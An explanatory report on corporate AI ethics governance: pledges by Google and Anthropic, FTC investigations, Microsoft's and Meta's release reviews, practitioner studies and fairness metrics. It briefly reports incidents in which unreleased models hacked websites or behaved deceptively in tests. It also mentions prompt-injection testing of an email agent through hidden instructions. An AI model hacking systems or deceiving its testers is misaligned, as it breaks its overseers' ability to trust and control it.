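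The study was fairly small, so it could have missed a modest effect, and it measured only what people said they would do. The control group had also heard that the company took ethics seriously, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague statement rather than with no statement. Nobody in the imaginary company enforced anything, but this limit makes the study quite a good test of an ethics statement, because those aren't enforced either.

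The researchers suggest that stories of past disasters may influence developers more than codes do. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run more cleanly during official tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write such software, while the other students were significantly more willing to. The researchers may be right, but they did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news could differ in other ways.

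Evidence from other fields is mixed. McNamara and colleagues list several earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) that may explain the difference. It found no detectable effect from merely having a code, but did find one where organisations built the code into their culture and actively enforced it. The first four of the six conditions may therefore achieve little without the fifth.

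### Is there a gap at all?

Ruster and Davis (2025) argue in *The Gaps that Never Were* that the metaphor of a gap between principles and practice misleads people into seeing the two as separate and fixed, and the work as a one-time move from one to the other. In fieldwork with three start-ups, they found that principles and practices were mixed together and changed each other over time. If they are right, another toolkit for "bridging the gap" may address the wrong problem.

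Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, reach a similar view from 14 interviews with people who work on AI tools against human trafficking. Almost everybody in that field cares about preventing exploitation, so greed or indifference can't explain much of what goes wrong. They argue that people's professions and institutions shape which problems they recognise as ethical. For example, some tools look for signs of trafficking in escort adverts, but the same signs appear in adverts for consensual sex work. An engineer might see this as a question of accuracy, while a support worker might see that police will visit women who are not victims. If the engineer's view prevails, the team may improve the accuracy score without ever discussing those visits.

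This correction is useful, and it suggests that companies should expect to revise a rule after trying it. But the three start-ups were already working on their principles, so one would expect principles and practice to mix there. In a company with 100,000 employees, the people who write the principles may never meet the people who train the models. "Gap" also fairly describes what the rejected applicant sees, which is a promise of fairness on a website and no reply to her complaint.

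Defenders of ethics statements can also argue that a statement gives employees a reason to refuse to do something unethical, which McNamara and colleagues mention among the known benefits of a code. An engineer who can cite a published principle is in a stronger position than one who can only express personal dislike. Mittelstadt saw some hope in the 2018 protests by Google employees, but he also warned that people who put the public's interest before the company's often suffer serious personal consequences. A statement therefore helps most where the company protects employees who cite it.

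Ethics washing is the use of ethical commitments to look responsible without changing priorities or practices. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) describes companies that take up AI ethics to win customers' trust while minimizing their own accountability. Such declarations mislead customers and, as Mittelstadt notes, also give politicians a reason not to regulate. The term should not cover every failure, such as when a firm tests its CV tool, misses a bias and then fixes it. Outsiders can rarely see a company's motives, so the best evidence is whether a promise has ever led the company to do something it would rather not have done.

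### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

In 2018, the year its employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reported that the list had four entries: weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate international law and human rights. According to Data Center Dynamics, the weapons entry covered technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and the surveillance entry only surveillance that broke international norms.

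On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of pledges from its AI principles. In a blog post, it explained the update by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, that governments and international bodies had published their own frameworks, and that there was a global competition for AI leadership. Google wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing their values should build AI that "supports national security". The post did not mention the deleted pledges. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about them, a Google spokesperson referred it to the post.

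The change can be reasonably defended. Democracies need weapons, and someone who thinks they should have good ones can reasonably think Google should help. A company can also change its mind after seven years. But Google did not make the argument about weapons directly, and it did not explain why it no longer needed a pledge on surveillance that breaks international norms. Competition is also a weak reason to drop such a promise, since the pledge only mattered if Google might one day want the business.

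The replacement is much harder to break. Google now promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh potential risks". An employee could have checked a project against the old list by asking whether it was a weapon. Under the new wording, she would have to show that Google's own assessment of the benefits was wrong. Google's next report (2026) described its work as still guided by its AI Principles, which is true if that means the new principles.

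### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's case is harder to judge, because both its promise and its explanation for dropping it were more detailed. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon. The policy set capability thresholds and the safeguards a model would need at each one. In wording quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models advance faster than its safeguards. This came close to meeting the third condition, a decision point that can stop a release, and went further by also covering training.

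Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the commitment to pause. The policy's justification is that developers face a collective action problem, which no company can solve alone. It argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

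Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that it was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and the research organisation RAND had described the strictest security standard the company had considered as "currently not possible".

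The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of public but non-binding safety goals.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered safety commitments from any AI lab worthless. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the research organisation GovAI, argue that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal and a worrying risk report probably won't. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own policies, and they object that Anthropic still largely assesses itself.

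Even so, Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote to the old promise let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without similar ones. The old policy also gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. On balance, they prefer an honest weaker policy to a strong one that the company would not follow.

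They are probably right about that choice, but the escape clause makes the episode look worse in another way. Many people believed the promise was firm, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct them, so for more than two years the company could benefit from a reputation for a stricter commitment than it had made. Still, the policy did change what Anthropic did, so this was not ethics washing in the full sense. To comply, for instance, the company built filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, and it has kept them.

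Anthropic also kept much of the policy's system of checks, including a named officer who oversees the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of whether the company follows the policy's main procedures. These meet several of the six conditions. Yet Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause even if it could not meet the commitments it retained. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May 2026.

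The Google and Anthropic cases expose a weakness in the six conditions. They test whether a rule binds a company only while the rule exists. Neither company had to break its rule openly, because each could rewrite it. A voluntary promise would be firmer if the company needed an outside body's consent to weaken it, or had to give a year's notice. Either requirement would also slow the correction of bad rules, and companies that call their policies "living documents" are unlikely to adopt one voluntarily.

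### How a promise can gain legal force

A company that deletes a promise from its website has still made that promise to the customers who relied on it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. A claim is deceptive, roughly, if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. No law requires the software firm to advertise that it tests every version of its tool for bias against people with career gaps. But if it advertises this and then skips the tests, it may have deceived the employers who bought the tool, and the FTC could act against it.

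In 2026 the FTC began to use these powers on the largest AI developers. It launched an investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). News of it broke on 30 September, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord on AI at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

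On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for evidence, each more than 50 pages long. The demands followed incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. According to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), the agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies told the public with what they did.

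The FTC went further on 26 October and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. Few ethics statements have had such consequences. But the FTC was still gathering evidence, and a demand for documents does not show that either company deceived anyone. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi wrote that the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this.

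State governments can bring such cases too. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

Consumer law has two drawbacks as a way of enforcing principles. First, specific claims are easier to punish than vague ones, so a cautious lawyer may advise the software firm to replace "we test every version" with "we care about fairness". The firm would then be safer in court but would fail the first of the six conditions. Second, consumer law fits the job applicant's case poorly. The employer bought the tool and may have relied on the firm's promises, but she may never have read them.

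## How a company reviews AI before release, and what staff report

A release review is a check that an AI system must pass before people can use it. It gives a company the chance to find a problem before it harms anyone, while regulators such as the FTC can punish a broken promise afterwards. Microsoft has described its reviews in detail. Researchers have spent years interviewing people who do this kind of work, and their accounts are less encouraging.

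### Microsoft's rules and the people who apply them

Microsoft first issued its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for its AI products, in 2019. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped with the latest rebuild. Microsoft says risk assessments used to cover a single model with one defined use, but a product may now combine several models with outside tools and act for its user. A team that tests each part separately can miss a problem that appears only when the parts work together.

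The new Standard sorts AI technology into three layers:

- Models, such as MAI-Image-2, which makes pictures from written descriptions.
- Platform services, such as Foundry Agent Service, which customers use to build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps).
- Applications, such as Copilot Health, which answers questions about health.

Each layer has core requirements, which always apply. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out which capabilities and uses need extra checks. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as AI agents. For example, a chatbot that holds open-ended conversations and remembers its users falls under a new Sensitive Interactions Policy. Its developers must use techniques that stop it from behaving like a person and set boundaries that keep users from becoming emotionally entangled with it. According to Microsoft's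 *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), systems with the strongest cyber capabilities also face some of the company's most rigorous checks.

This design lets Microsoft add rules for a new capability without rewriting the rest, but it depends on someone noticing that a product has that capability. The Office of Responsible AI, a central team, therefore gives guidance on capabilities such as long-term memory before formal rules exist.

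Microsoft's Responsible AI Council is at the top of this structure and holds quarterly oversight meetings. The company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council, and its members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business. Division leaders put policy changes into effect. Below them, "champions" in the product groups help colleagues follow the Standard from day to day.

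Putting senior executives in charge helps because they can probably make a product group obey a rule, but they also answer for how well the products sell. The champions are in a similar position at a lower level. They know the product well, but they work alongside the people who want to launch it. Microsoft does not say how much working time champions get for this job, or what happens when one disagrees with a manager.

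### From questionnaire to review

A Microsoft employee with a new product starts by answering a few factual questions about it. Software then sorts the product by risk and sends the team the requirements that apply. Microsoft has not published the questions, but a factual one would be "Does the product give health advice?" rather than "Is the product risky?" Employees can answer a factual question without training in responsible AI, and it is harder to slant the answer to speed up a launch. Microsoft has added quality checks on the sorting, which seems wise because a wrong answer could mean a product gets less scrutiny than it needs.

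Some products also need a Sensitive Use review, in which the Office of Responsible AI works with the product team. Any one of three possible effects triggers it:

- The system could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets healthcare first.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. Microsoft's example is a system that raises safety alerts in an industrial workplace.
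- It could restrict people's human rights, as cameras with image recognition might do to the right of assembly in a public square.

The CV tool would need a review under the first of these, since a job is a life opportunity. The triggers cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so a firm could not avoid review by saying that its tool only advises recruiters if anyone could predict that busy recruiters would reject everybody below the cut-off.

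From July 2025 to June 2026, the Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases, nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has processed since 2019. More than 30% concerned AI agents and similar systems. Nearly 30% involved products built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences.

Over the same twelve months, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through pre-release review, or about ten every working day. Many were presumably small features that needed little attention. Few can have received the most demanding kind of test, because Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose members attack a system to find its weaknesses, carried out just over 100 operations in 2025.

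### Copilot Health, from first risks to release

People ask Microsoft's consumer products more than 50 million health questions a day. Copilot Health is a separate space within the Copilot assistant where users can combine their questions, health records and data from devices such as fitness trackers. Because health information is sensitive, the product needed a Sensitive Use review. Microsoft describes the work in stages that follow the NIST framework.

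The product team and the Office of Responsible AI began by identifying risks, including that answers might not rest on credible medical sources and that the assistant might answer without asking for information it needed. Microsoft gives the example of a user who mentions calf pain but not a recent long-haul flight. A correct answer about muscle strain could then be dangerous, because the pain might come from a blood clot.

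The team then tested for these risks. It ran large-scale automated tests that clinical and safety experts had helped design. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, judged whether the product was clear, helpful and safe. Red-teamers looked for unusual cases where it might fail.

The team then dealt with each risk separately. It used a framework from the US National Academy of Medicine to favour credible sources, and added answer cards written by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. It designed the assistant to ask follow-up questions, such as how long a symptom has lasted, to fill gaps in what users say.

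In May 2026 Microsoft released Copilot Health to selected adults in the United States, a group that matched the people in its earlier user research. A limited release can help the team find problems while they affect relatively few people.

This process is sensible, and Microsoft matches each risk it names with a specific measure. Outsiders can't tell how well the measures work, though, because Microsoft doesn't say how often the assistant fails to ask an important question, or how low that rate had to be before release. Microsoft lists Copilot Health among the systems covered by its ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but that standard concerns the company's processes, so the certificate doesn't include the failure rate either.

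Copilot Cowork is an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for an office worker. Its developers tested whether attackers could take control of it, for example by hiding instructions in material it reads. Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" but, again, doesn't say higher than what. The safeguards are easier to assess. Cowork can access only what its user can, and it must get approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. That exception is convenient, but a user who gives broad permission at the start may not see a bad email before it goes out.

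### After release

Microsoft logs what its AI systems do and checks the logs for signs of attack. It has also written incident playbooks on 13 topics, with step-by-step instructions for responding when something goes wrong. In 2025 its security response centre received over 11,000 reports, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. About 28% of these cases did not involve a vulnerability, 21% involved the disclosure of information, and 13% involved harm that came from the AI.

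In one incident, outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the audit log, the customer's record of who has opened what. A second set of Microsoft logs did capture this activity. Microsoft's investigators analysed over 90 million entries, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw against customers, and fixed the audit log. Checks before release had evidently missed the flaw, so Microsoft needed outside researchers to find it and the second set of logs to investigate it.

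A reporting system works best for faults that people can see. If the CV tool took a few points off everyone who had cared for a sick parent, no single applicant would know, so nobody would report it. The firm would have to find the fault by comparing results across thousands of applicants.

### What the review figures leave out

Microsoft counts the 450 Sensitive Use cases and nearly 2,500 generative AI releases that teams submitted, but does not say how many it refused, delayed or changed. Its description of the generative AI releases also varies. In one place it says it "assessed" them, and in another it says teams submitted them "to receive guidance", which a team could presumably decline to follow.

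The figures therefore measure how active the reviewers were and very little of what they achieved. The count would be 450 whether reviewers forced major changes to 200 products or approved everything within an hour.

The number of refusals alone would not show how well the review works. A company might refuse almost nothing because its staff know the rules and drop bad ideas early, or because reviewers suggest changes until the product is acceptable. A high refusal rate could mean that staff have not read the Standard. It would be more useful to know how many products passed unchanged, passed with conditions, or were never released, and how many later incidents involved products that had passed. Microsoft may want to protect its customers' plans, but totals would not reveal them, and the company already breaks down its security cases by type to a tenth of a percent.

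Testing before release sometimes changes a product. Testers of MAI-Image-1, an earlier image model, found that it could put children in a picture when the user had not asked for any, for instance in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the safety filter stricter, even though it would block some harmless pictures. This is good evidence that safety can take priority over usefulness when the conflict is minor. It is weaker evidence about large conflicts, because Microsoft chose which cases to publish and none of them describes a product that failed its review.

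Of the six conditions for governance, Microsoft does quite well on specific rules, named roles and recorded evidence. Its Sensitive Uses team sits outside the product teams but within the company. The power to stop a release is the hardest condition to confirm. Microsoft says it bars some "restricted" uses when it deploys AI applications from other companies. It also says the team behind a customer-service agent on its website halts deployment if the agent misses its quality targets, but it gives no example of either happening.

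### What people in the industry report

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies that draw on the people who do the work, which makes the studies a useful check on company accounts. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. They included peer-reviewed studies up to August 2025, the earliest from 2019. Two researchers annotated the papers in a structured way, and the whole group helped sort the findings into themes.

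Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants. Only two studies ran controlled experiments. The studies therefore provide good evidence of what practitioners experience, but poor evidence of which practices make AI systems safer or fairer.

Deng and colleagues found real progress. The table shows how practice changed between the earlier and later studies, and what people still found difficult.

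| Area | Earlier studies, to about 2022 | Later studies, from about 2023 | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Individual enthusiasts took on the work | Companies employ specialist engineers, designers and policy analysts | Too few people, sometimes with little job security |
| Fairness testing | Many had done none; some found bias "by happenstance" | Many have set procedures, and some teams consider bias while still defining the problem | Staff misunderstand the measures |
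| Documentation | Often missing or piecemeal | More standard, and part of some people's performance targets | Inconsistent formats and unclear ownership |
| Toolkits | Many practitioners had never used one | Teams adapt them to their own products | Too general, and mostly limited to a model's outputs |

Most evidence of this progress comes from comparing different people at different companies, so some of the apparent change may reflect who took part. Vaast (2025) avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

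Responsible AI work gets too little time and money, even though it is considered important in principle. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often give it a lower priority than other AI development. The people who do this work often have to fit it into schedules and budgets set by product teams. If a launch date leaves two days for a fairness test that needs two weeks, they run a superficial one. When their work would cost money or delay a launch, managers often push back. Many practitioners take on tasks beyond their formal jobs to keep the work going, and some burn out.

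Expertise is also scarce, again according to more than 120 papers. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded people's sex. That would not work for the CV tool, since a maternity break or membership of a women's football club can also reveal a person's sex. Microsoft reports that 99% of its employees have completed conduct training in which responsible AI is a prominent topic. Such training probably raises awareness, but Deng and colleagues found that awareness had already grown, while few practitioners had the skill to use a fairness test properly.

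Some researchers have proposed algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that approve medical experiments. Deng and colleagues found that these boards are still rare and that existing ones often lack resources or clear authority. This makes it more important to know whether Microsoft's reviewers can refuse a product.

Practitioners who want more support often find that the law is their best argument. A manager who would not delay a launch for fairness may delay it to avoid a fine, and even the prospect of a new law can lead a company to hire people. But the company may then do whatever looks compliant. Deng and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman, who showed how this happened with American laws against workplace discrimination. Employers set up human resources procedures, and courts treated these as evidence of good conduct even when employers had not changed their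 behavior.

Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for inclusion. They have little obvious reason to exaggerate how badly companies support this work, so the affiliation is a bigger concern for the findings about progress. The review does not grade Microsoft or any other individual company.

The narrow range of the studies is a bigger limitation. Only nine included participants from Asia, and most looked at older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI, so practice at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic could be quite different. The 120 papers also don't represent three-quarters of companies, because researchers may have studied the same large firms more than once. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI may also care about it more than their colleagues do, and feel more neglected. But this selection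 alone is unlikely to explain the complaint, because studies have kept reporting it since 2019, including recent ones from companies that had created specialist roles.

### Ninety minutes at a start-up

Start-ups find this work harder than large companies do, because it takes resources they need to survive. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos ran a workshop on the AI Act at one start-up, where the leadership allowed only 90 minutes of paid time for it. In November 2025, eight employees wrote down what they already did for each requirement and what they still needed. They then charted their ideas by effort and impact.

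The Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs. The developers already wanted a way to trace errors, since customers' descriptions were often incomplete, so they installed one tool for both purposes. Another rule says that people should know when they are dealing with AI, and this needed almost no work because the product's design already made it clear. But the developers saw technical documentation and formal risk management as box-ticking, and both ended up in the "Money Pit" corner of the chart, for things that take a lot of effort and achieve little.

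Afterwards, one participant wrote that governance now seemed less like "a necessary evil", but seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product improvements for time and resources. Both answers are believable, though some participants may have been polite because the survey came from a colleague who works in AI governance. Nobody yet knows whether the more positive attitude will last. The firm also had time to choose, because its products were not high-risk under the Act.

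The most practical step came after the workshop, when the governance officer and the chief technology officer drew up a 12-month plan and put its tasks into the software that developers already used to organise their work. New features can still take priority over governance tasks, but everyone can see which tasks are unfinished.

### A charter for fifty businesses

Microsoft can send products from across the company to one central team, but this would be hard for some companies because their businesses largely run themselves. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) studies a multinational with more than 50 business units in areas such as retail and hospitality. Each unit had its own data systems and made its own decisions about AI. The researchers do not name the company, but five of the nine work at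 LVMH, the luxury goods group.

The group had a responsible AI charter that formally applied to every unit. The researchers found that much of the central guidance was only advisory in practice, and that its influence depended on personal relationships and on whether a unit had someone who cared about it. Some teams measured fairness when they evaluated a model, while others looked only at performance. The group supplied tools for testing fairness, but teams did not know which measures suited their product.

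Companies often had no single route for reporting a high-risk project to the centre. When something went wrong after release, a unit might fix it without telling anyone. For example, if a hotel business discovered that its hiring tool marked down older applicants, a perfume business in the same group could go on using a similar tool for years without hearing about the problem.

The researchers propose a framework called ARGO, which has three layers. The group sets minimum standards, including shared templates, defined roles and a checklist for spotting high-risk uses. Central experts supply tools, training and advice. The units apply these to their own products, run their own reviews and report incidents. The researchers advise companies to "prioritize visibility over control", so that the centre at least knows where the group uses AI and who has evaluated it.

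Visibility is a reasonable place to start, because nobody can review a system they don't know about, but it may not be enough for the riskiest products. If head office can see that a unit has skipped its review but can't act, the standard isn't really a minimum. The group would do better to keep some control over high-risk uses and leave the rest to the units. ARGO is also still a proposal. The researchers compare it on paper with centralised and fully decentralised governance but report no test in practice. Their assessment relied on interviews and documents, without access to code or data, so it can't show whether the units with better procedures also had better systems.

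### Meta's automated reviews

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR published *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). The article cited internal documents indicating that Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, would soon automate up to 90% of its risk reviews. Human reviewers had previously done almost all of this work, checking, for example, whether a new feature could violate users' privacy or harm children. Teams could not launch a feature widely without their approval.

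Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that it audits the automated decisions. NPR's documents showed that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both could be true, since even a product for teenagers needs some trivial changes. The effect of automation would then depend heavily on who decides what counts as low-risk.

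Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to NPR's "unfortunate mischaracterizations", according to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*. Meta said the changes to its risk assessments had nothing to do with replacing human reviews. Five months later, it cut jobs in its risk division. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for products, said technology could now handle routine processes, according to Shibu (2025) in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reported more than 100 job losses and quoted Protti's memo on the move away from "bespoke, manual reviews". Both accounts rely on Business Insider's reporting, so they count as one source, but the memo makes Meta's earlier denial hard to accept.

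Meta's process begins much like Microsoft's, with a questionnaire and an automatic list of requirements. The main difference afterwards is that any of Microsoft's three triggers for a Sensitive Use review brings in a central team, whereas at Meta, according to NPR's documents, the product team mostly decides whether to ask for a human review. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most engineers are not privacy experts and that privacy is not the main thing Meta evaluates them on. Meta evaluates product teams partly on how fast they launch. Krieger also said that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking that missed significant risks.

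There is a good case for some automation. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, told NPR that "humans can only do so much" in the time they have, though she added that people need to check the systems. Reviewers who spend time on changes to the colour of a button will have less attention for a chatbot aimed at teenagers. Software may also apply a rule more consistently than a tired reviewer.

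Meta's audits could catch some mistakes, but probably not the rare and serious ones. Suppose software decides 900 cases and gets two of them badly wrong. If auditors recheck 50 at random, they have only about an 11% chance of picking at least one of the two. Random checks are much better at finding errors the software makes often. To catch rare dangers, Meta would need to have a person review certain kinds of product every time, even if the questionnaire doesn't suggest it and the team doesn't ask.

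Meta has been under FTC oversight since 2012, and current and former employees told NPR that this is why it must review products for privacy. An internal announcement said that Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would continue to handle decisions about products and user data in the EU, which has stricter rules for online platforms. A new Instagram feature may therefore get more human scrutiny before release in Madrid than in Chicago.

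## Fairness: what is measured and what has to be chosen

A reviewer who has to decide whether a product is fair needs to know what to compare. Researchers have defined dozens of fairness metrics, as Bell, Bynum and colleagues note in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023). Most of them rest on one of four ideas:

- Equal treatment: the system applies one rule to everybody and ignores group membership. If two CVs differ only in the applicant's sex, they get the same score.
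- Equal selection rates: the same share of each group gets the outcome, such as an interview. Researchers also call this statistical parity.
- Equal error rates: among people in the same position, mistakes are equally common in each group. Honest benefit claimants from two groups run the same risk of a false accusation, and dishonest ones have the same chance of getting away with it.
- Equal predictive value: when the system flags somebody, it is right equally often for each group.

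Equal treatment is the easiest to promise, but it does little when other information gives the group away.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical test of selection rates comes from American employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The guidelines include the four-fifths rule, which uses this formula:

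impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group with the highest rate

If the ratio is below 0.8, the agencies generally treat it as evidence that the procedure disadvantages the group. Suppose an employer interviews 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women. The ratio is 0.21 / 0.30, or 0.70, so the employer would need to justify its procedure. It has not necessarily broken the law, because it may be able to show that the job requires what the procedure tests. New York City's bias-audit law also uses impact ratios.

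### A fraud check on two groups

Suppose a benefits office runs a fraud check on 1,000 people from each of two groups, and later learns who had really committed fraud.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True fraud cases | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 75% | 75% |
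| Detection (share of fraud cases flagged) | 60% | 60% |
| False alarms (share of honest people flagged) | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |
| People not flagged | 60% | 84% |

An honest person in group A is four times as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in group B, even though the check finds the same share of the fraud in each group. An investigator who sees only the flags will probably think the check is fair, since three in four are correct for both groups.

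The check also fails the four-fifths rule. If we treat not being flagged as the good outcome, the impact ratio is 0.60 / 0.84, or about 0.71. This result depends heavily on how many people the office flags. If it flagged a tenth as many in each group, 96% of group A and 98.4% of group B would not be flagged, and the ratio would be 0.98, well above the 0.8 threshold. Members of group A would still be two and a half times as likely to be flagged. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns about this kind of choice, noting that even switching between ratios and differences can hide possible discrimination.

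### Why better engineering can't remove the conflict

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, showed how these measures constrain each other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that, in the terms of the example, looks like this:

false alarm rate = (fraud cases ÷ honest people) × (wrong flags ÷ correct flags) × detection rate

For group A that is 500/500 × 100/300 × 0.6, or 20%. For group B it is 200/800 × 40/120 × 0.6, or 5%. The middle fraction is the same for both groups because precision is equal, and detection is 60% for both. The difference comes entirely from the ratio of fraud cases to honest people, which is four times as high in group A. The office can't change that ratio by rewriting its software.

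Suppose the engineers cut the false alarm rate in group A to 5% without missing any more fraud. Group A would then have 300 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, so 92% of its flags would be correct, against 75% for group B. The false alarm rates would match, but investigators would now have a reason to take flags on people in group A more seriously.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. In these data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended,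 compared with 39% of white defendants. If high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups and COMPAS identified the same share of reoffenders in each, this difference alone would make Black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6 times as likely to be rated high risk as white defendants who did not.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They started from three conditions:

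- Calibration within groups: if the tool gives people a 70% risk, about 70% of them turn out to be true cases, and this holds in each group.
- Balance for true cases: people who are true cases get the same average score in each group.
- Balance for everyone else: people who are not true cases also get the same average score in each group.

A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so replacing the software with a human caseworker who puts a percentage on each claim would not remove the conflict.

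### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out exact equality, which few people need. Bell and colleagues studied what is possible if a company accepts small gaps, and mentioned differences in false alarm rates of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points as possibly acceptable. In their analysis and in experiments on five real datasets, they found many models that kept precision, false alarms and missed cases roughly equal across groups, even with moderately different base rates. This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that the three conditions can nearly hold only when a tool is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal, because "nearly" can cover quite a wide range in practice.

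Whether the fraud check counts as fair depends heavily on how large a gap between groups is tolerated. If its flags were correct 90% of the time, and detection stayed at 60%, false alarms would fall to about 6.7% in group A and 1.7% in group B. The gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to 5. Some offices would accept that, even though honest people in group A would still be four times as likely as those in group B to be falsely accused.

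The theorem also takes the base rates as given, but in practice they come from records. An office that has investigated group A more closely for years will have found more of that group's fraud. COMPAS has the same problem, because the police record only the crimes they find out about. A company that attributes an unequal result to base rates should have to show where it got them.

### Is the choice a moral one?

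A company that can't equalise every measure has to choose among them, and many researchers conclude that the choice is moral. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Each measure protects people from a different wrong. Equal false alarm rates mean that honest people in every group are equally likely to be flagged, while equal precision lets investigators treat flags from every group alike. The equation shows that the office can't have both along with equal detection, but it gives no reason to prefer one measure over another.

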